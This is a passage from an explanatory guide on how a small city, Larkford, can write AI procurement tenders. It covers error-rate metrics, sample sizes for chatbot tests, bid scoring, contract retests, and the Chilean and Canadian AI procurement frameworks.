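| Transparency and explainability | "Answers must be transparent" | Every answer links to a city page, and at least 95% of the links in the test support the answer |
| Human oversight and control | "Staff remain in control" | Four out of five clerks can switch off a chatbot topic within two minutes, without calling the supplier |
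| User competence and cognitive load | "The tool must be user-friendly" | After an hour's training, clerks find at least eight of ten errors planted in a transcript |
| Accountability and traceability | "There must be an audit trail" | The city can download a log of each question, answer, source page and model version |
| Adaptivity and predictability | "Quality must remain high" | No new model goes live until it passes the city's retest |

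According to the paper, an oversight feature can be "technically present but practically unusable", for example because the interface is bad or staff are in a hurry. A demonstration by the supplier's salesperson would not reveal this, so Larkford has its clerks do the tasks. The planted errors also test how carefully the clerks check a transcript, which matters because they are the last safeguard before publication.

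A buyer should also specify what the system must explain, to whom and when. When Larkford's residents get an answer, they need a page to check it against, and an auditor needs the log months later. Neither needs an account of the LLM's internal workings, which the supplier probably couldn't provide.

The taxonomy comes from published research and has not been tried in a real tender. A precise requirement can also be bad. For example, if Larkford tested only the links, a chatbot could pass by linking to the right page even if it misquoted that page.

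### Word errors by language and accent

Larkford judges the transcription tool by its word error rate, which is the number of substituted, deleted and inserted words divided by the number of words in a reference transcript that a person has typed and checked. Suppose a speaker says "Tenants do not have to pay the late fee before the hearing", which is 12 words. The software produces "Tenants do have to pay the late fee before the the herring". It has deleted "not", inserted a second "the" and substituted "herring" for "hearing", so the rate is (1 + 1 + 1) / 12 = 25%.

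If the software had made only the first mistake, the rate would fall to 1 / 12, or about 8%, but the sentence would still tell tenants the opposite of what the speaker said. Larkford therefore also counts serious errors separately, meaning those that change a number, a name, a date, a decision or whether something is allowed.

An average can also hide poor performance for some speakers. One bidder's results might look like this:

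| Speakers | Words in reference | Errors | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| English, local accents | 7,000 | 350 | 5% |
| English, Spanish or Vietnamese accents | 1,500 | 210 | 14% |
| Spanish | 1,000 | 100 | 10% |
| Vietnamese | 500 | 130 | 26% |
| All | 10,000 | 790 | 7.9% |

The bidder could truthfully advertise an error rate below 8%, although the tool gets about one Vietnamese word in four wrong. Larkford sets a limit of 10% for each row. It tests on about 3,000 words per row from at least ten speakers, because a long recording of one clear speaker would show little about how well the tool handles other people's speech.

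The city can choose the limit by working out how long corrections take. An hour of speech contains roughly 8,000 words. If a clerk needs five seconds to correct each error, a 10% error rate means 67 minutes of corrections and a 26% rate means almost three hours. Above some error rate, it is quicker to have a person type the transcript.

The tender also has to specify how to count errors. Written Vietnamese has spaces between syllables, so two bidders could get different error rates from the same transcript if one counts syllables and the other counts words. Bidders might also disagree about whether "$15" matches "fifteen dollars". Larkford publishes its rules with a few worked examples, then scores every bidder's transcripts itself with the same free software.

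The four reference transcripts total 12,000 words, or an hour and a half of speech. A typist who needs five hours per recorded hour would take seven or eight hours, though the city has to find people who can transcribe Spanish and Vietnamese. Larkford asks speakers for permission to use their recordings and doesn't give bidders the recordings in advance.

### How many questions are enough

Larkford wants fewer than 5% of the chatbot's answers to be wrong. Suppose it asks 400 questions in English and gets 12 wrong answers. That is 3%, which looks like a pass, but another 400 questions could have produced 8 wrong answers or 18. A confidence interval shows which true error rates fit the result reasonably well. The Wilson interval is a good choice for small percentages:

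(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the share of wrong answers, n is the number of questions, and z is 1.96 for a two-sided 95% interval. With p = 0.03 and n = 400, the interval runs from about 1.7% to 5.2%. The true error rate could therefore be slightly above 5%, so the test result doesn't yet show that the chatbot meets the limit.

A purchasing officer doesn't need to use the formula. The tender can simply state the largest number of wrong answers that keeps the top of the interval below 5%:

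| Questions | Wrong answers allowed | As a share |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 0% |
| 200 | 3 | 1.5% |
| 400 | 11 | 2.75% |
| 800 | 27 | 3.4% |

A larger test is less likely to reject good products. A chatbot that is wrong 2% of the time has only a 13% chance of answering all 100 questions correctly in a small test, but about an 89% chance of making at most 11 mistakes in 400. A city that ran the small test and enforced the 5% limit strictly would reject most of the chatbots it ought to buy.

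The questions have to be reasonably independent of each other. Asking 40 questions in ten wordings each helps show whether wording matters, but the city would learn much more about its other topics from 400 different questions.

Larkford wants no serious errors. On 300 of its 400 questions, a wrong answer could cause a resident to lose money, a home or a legal right. If the true rate of serious errors is r, the chance of seeing none in n independent trials is (1 − r)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives a one-sided upper bound on r of roughly 3 / n, so a clean result on 300 questions means that the rate is probably below 1%. If residents ask 500 such questions a month, a chatbot that passed could still make up to five serious errors in that month. A small city can't afford a test that would rule this out, so Larkford keeps its telephone line open at the same hours as before.

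A requirement of no serious errors is also strict. A chatbot that makes one serious error in 500 answers would pass only about 55% of the time. Larkford therefore requires the supplier to find and fix the cause of a first serious error, rather than failing the chatbot immediately. The city then asks 50 new questions on the same topic, because a correct answer to the original question on the second try proves very little.

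Larkford translates all 400 questions so that it can ask the full set in each of its three languages. If it split the 400 between the languages, it could allow only one wrong answer in each. Writing the questions takes 67 hours, as in the federal benefits agency's test. Translating them into two more languages, at three minutes per translation, adds 40 hours, and marking the 1,200 answers adds another 40.

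That is 147 hours, or nearly four weeks of one person's time, for a product that costs $30,000 a year. That much work is hard for one small city to justify, but much easier if several cities share the questions.

### Scoring the bids

Larkford can't run the full test on every bid, so it rejects bids that miss a mandatory requirement, then invites up to three chatbot suppliers to a trial with 100 questions in each language. The trial questions differ from those in the acceptance test because the suppliers will see the trial questions in their logs.

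The city uses the trial only to rank the bids. Because the trial is small, the city treats scores as close as 93% and 95% as equal. A bid's accuracy score is its score in its weakest language, which gives suppliers a reason to improve their systems' Vietnamese.

The weight given to price can decide which bid wins. Suppose bid A scores 80 for quality and 100 for price, while bid B scores 95 for quality and 70 for price. If price counts for 60% of the total, A wins by 92 points to 80. If price counts for 25%, B wins by 88.75 to 85. Larkford chooses 25%, because the bids differ by only a few thousand dollars and the staff time needed to deal with wrong answers would cost more than that.

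Residents should help write the trial questions, because officials tend to ask neatly worded ones. Saxena, Chambers and colleagues (2025), in *Emerging Practices in Participatory AI Design in Public Sector Innovation*, suggest going further by contractually requiring suppliers to hold community workshops on a system's design and testing. They acknowledge limited evidence that such participation leads to more responsible AI. Larkford takes the smaller step of paying 30 residents to type in questions as they would at home, in whatever language they prefer.

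### Acceptance, updates and exit

Like several cities in the study by Johnson and colleagues, Larkford signs before it can use the full product, but its contract makes the first payment depend on the acceptance test and lets the city leave without charge if the product fails twice. To pass, the chatbot can make at most 11 mistakes in 400 answers in each language, and the clerks have to complete their tasks. Even a chatbot with a true error rate of 2% has only about a 70% chance of passing in all three languages at the first attempt, so it is fair to allow a second attempt with new questions.

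The supplier must give 30 days' notice before it changes the underlying model, as in the US government's clause for major versions. Larkford then tests the new version on its questions and compares the answers with the old ones one by one. Suppose the old version got 10 of the 400 English questions wrong and the new one gets 22 wrong, having fixed 4 of the old mistakes and made 16 new ones. If the update had made no real difference, each of those 20 changes would be equally likely to go either way. Twenty coin tosses produce a split at least as uneven as 16 to 4 only about once in 85 attempts, so the new version is probably worse.

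The supplier can read Larkford's questions in its logs after each test, so the city replaces a quarter of them every time. It runs the full set for a new model and 100 questions per language for smaller changes.

If the chatbot fails a retest, the city can protect residents by immediately switching off the affected language or topic and sending those users to staff. It stops paying for that part until the supplier repairs it, which the supplier must do within ten working days. After two failed repairs in a year, the city can end the contract and recover any advance payments.

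A supplier loses no money over a fault that it finds itself, reports and repairs on time. Otherwise, it might be better off not looking for faults. Larkford also caps the supplier's liability at one year's fees, except for misuse of residents' data, because a ten-person firm can't insure itself against unlimited claims.

The contract lasts a year and renews only if the product passes a retest. When the contract ends, the supplier has 30 days to hand over the logs, transcripts and translated terms in a format that other software can read, delete its copies and confirm the deletion in writing. If no bidder meets the limit in Vietnamese, Larkford buys the product for English and Spanish and spends the difference on interpreters.

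### Chile's standard tender documents

A city like Larkford would save a lot of work if its national government had already written most of these conditions. Chile's purchasing agency, ChileCompra, worked with GobLab, a public innovation lab at Universidad Adolfo Ibáñez, to develop standard tender documents for AI, which they tested on two purchases. One was a model to detect fraud in the National Health Fund, and the other was a tool to measure the quality of legal services that the Public Defender's Office had outsourced, according to Open Contracting Partnership's *Best practices in procuring AI* (2025).

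The documents became mandatory in December 2022. They required bidders to analyse risks and check their data and models for bias. ChileCompra revoked them a year later because of a new procurement law. ChileCompra's current guidance dates from March 2026 and is not binding. It suggests clauses on algorithmic audits, data protection and security. OECD's *Public Procurement Directive No. 44/2026 for Data Science and Artificial Intelligence Projects* (2026) summarises the guidance and describes its results as mostly "expected".

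A buyer could easily miss that the 2022 documents have been revoked. The registry entry in Universidad de los Andes' *Administrative Basis for the Procurement of Data Science and Artificial Intelligence Projects* marks them as no longer in force, but the OECD's *Governing with Artificial Intelligence* describes the templates without mentioning this.

*When Purchasing AI, Chile's Social Security and Medical Insurance Agency Grapples* (Kaye, 2024) gives the best account of the documents in use. About 80 people at this agency, SUSESO, decide appeals over medical leave and similar claims, and they had received around 200,000 in the previous year. In 2023, SUSESO used the documents to buy a model that helps manage claims and to commission an audit of a model it already had.

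Rodrigo Moya, who manages the projects, thought the template was rigid and gave too much weight to price and competition. He wanted more weight on suppliers' experience with data protection, bias and explaining a model's results. The template also lacked guidance on how staff and the model should share decisions, which was the agency's hardest question. But Moya believed the template had made suppliers analyse and document the impact of their systems. It also helped him persuade colleagues in finance that these things mattered, and pushed him to spend time on them despite his deadlines.

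In a small city, a compulsory template could give the one person who worries about wrong answers a reason that a busy manager has to accept. Still, the evidence is one official's opinion of two purchases, and Kaye does not compare SUSESO's models with models bought without the template.

GobLab was SUSESO's outside evaluator, with tools for scoring transparency and bias. It also joined weekly meetings about how to develop the claims model and which variables to train it on. An expert who is there from the start can catch mistakes while they are easy to fix, but may be reluctant to fail a model they helped design. If Larkford hired a university lab, it would have the lab write and mark the tests but not advise the supplier.

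The Chilean documents would also need changes for language tools. They were meant for services such as user profiling, fraud detection and predictive models, according to OECD's *Formato tipo de bases administrativas para la adquisición de proyectos*. One of SUSESO's fairness measures, the disparate impact ratio, divides one group's rate of favourable results by another's. If a model approved 48% of women's claims and 60% of men's, the ratio would be 0.8. A transcription tool doesn't make approval decisions, so Larkford compares groups' error rates instead.

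### Canada's supplier list and impact assessment

Canada's federal government checks AI suppliers before any particular purchase. Public Services and Procurement Canada published its first list of qualified suppliers in January 2019, after 74 of 87 applicants qualified, according to its *Artificial intelligence source list*. Departments hold smaller competitions among the listed firms. The current version, the Government of Canada's *List of interested Artificial Intelligence (AI) suppliers*, has about 245 entries in three bands, for contracts of up to C$1 million, C$4 million and C$37.5 million.

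The list seems reasonably open to small firms. More than 100 entries are start-ups, and the Investigative Journalism Foundation reported in 2025 that dozens of small and medium-sized businesses were trying to join. Suppliers pay no fee to bid, according to CanadaBuys' *Invitation to Qualify to Artificial Intelligence Source List*. Applying still takes time and does not guarantee work.

Suppliers on the list can also promise to ask each department for the results of its impact assessment, so they can help reduce the risks. Fewer than a third have made this promise, although it is not legally binding and has no effect on later bids.

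It is hard to tell how much business goes through the list. The Government of Canada's *Artificial intelligence source list* names nine departments that have used it since the first contract in July 2019, but gives no totals and no evaluation of what they bought. Spending data don't help much. CFJC Today's *Federal government spent more than $800M on AI agreements over 3 years* (2026) says federal bodies reported about $831 million in AI agreements between January 2023 and March 2026, including for a transcription tool called Wordly. That sum mixes purchases with investments in Canadian companies, and some bodies, including the national police, couldn't provide figures because they don't track AI contracts centrally.

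The list is for federal departments, so if Larkford were in Canada, it could look up suppliers in the list but not order through it. A supplier's place on the list also would not show whether its chatbot gives correct answers in Vietnamese.

Canada's impact assessment is easier for a city to reuse, because the government has published it under an open licence. Federal departments must complete it for systems that make or support administrative decisions. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about measures to reduce it, worth up to 77. If a project earns at least 80% of the points for those measures, its risk score is reduced by 15%. The final score, as a percentage of 169, places the project on one of four levels.

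For example, a project with 45 risk points scores 27%, which is Level II (moderate impact). The discount reduces this to 38.25 points, or 23%, which is Level I (little or no impact). The Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* explains that an outside expert has to review projects from Level II upwards, so good answers about safeguards can remove the need for anyone independent to check them.

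The instructions can mislead buyers without specialists, because anyone who doesn't know the answer to a question has to choose the lowest-scoring option. This is cautious for questions about safeguards, since the project gets no credit. But on questions about risk, a city that knows nothing about its supplier's algorithm gets a lower risk score than one that has found a problem. Larkford would do better to mark those questions as unanswered and send them to the supplier.

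Departments complete the assessment when they begin designing a system and again before it goes live. Larkford would find the first round useful before it writes the tender, though many of the questions concern decisions about individuals, which its chatbot isn't allowed to make.

Departments had published 22 assessments by August 2024, according to *How Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment Process and Algorithm Has Evolved* (Kaye, 2024). Nearly half of them covered systems at the immigration department. Canada's first public register of federal AI, released in November 2025, lists 409 systems from 42 organisations. Most of these are internal tools, many of which may not need an assessment, so the gap doesn't prove that departments are breaking the rule.

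The register could help other buyers learn which products work, since outside suppliers built 38% of the systems. But *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) found that the register's entries rarely explain how staff learn to interpret a system's output or recognise its failures. Many don't mention any limitations. The study covered only what departments had written in the register, so the systems may be better or worse than their entries suggest.

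### Sharing the tests and the costs

Chile's documents and Canada's list would save Larkford some drafting and searching, but not the 147 hours of testing. Other cities could share that work. According to the OECD, the GovAI Coalition launched the AI Contract Hub for sharing contracts in February 2025 with the company Pavilion. A hub for sharing test questions and results would probably help small cities more.

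Suppose Larkford and four neighbouring cities share 300 of the 400 questions, covering state benefits, tenants' rights and other rules that are the same in all five. Writing and translating those takes 80 hours, or 16 hours per city. Each city then spends about 27 hours adding 100 questions about its own taxes, permits and rubbish collection, and 40 hours marking its own chatbot's answers. Larkford's total falls from 147 hours to about 83. If the cities buy the same chatbot and it gives the same answers to the shared questions, they can also divide most of the marking.

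The transcription test is even easier to share, because a Vietnamese speaker in the next town is about as hard to transcribe as one in Larkford. The cities could share a set of recordings with reference transcripts and keep some of them private. They could add new speakers each year and publish every product's results by language and accent.

An outside evaluator can do the parts that need special skills, such as checking the design of the test or marking answers in a language nobody at city hall reads. The city should choose and pay the evaluator, to avoid the incentives that weakened TRUSTe's privacy seal. Larkford's budget might cover three days of a statistician's time and a week of a translator's.

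Testing also costs suppliers money. If a two-person firm needs 40 hours, at $75 an hour, to set up its chatbot with Larkford's pages for the trial, it spends $3,000, or a tenth of the first year's fee. If it wins one trial in three, it spends $9,000 for each contract it wins. Larkford reduces this by limiting the trial to three bidders and paying each of them $1,500. Shared results would help small suppliers more, since a firm could pass the common test once and show the result to all five cities.

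Open Contracting Partnership reports that lack of knowledge was as much of a difficulty in Chile as money. Many potential suppliers, including large ones, were unfamiliar with the ethical requirements, so GobLab had to write guides and provide training, particularly for the start-ups the project was meant to support. Larkford can do this on a smaller scale by publishing 20 sample questions with marked answers and holding a one-hour video call for potential bidders.
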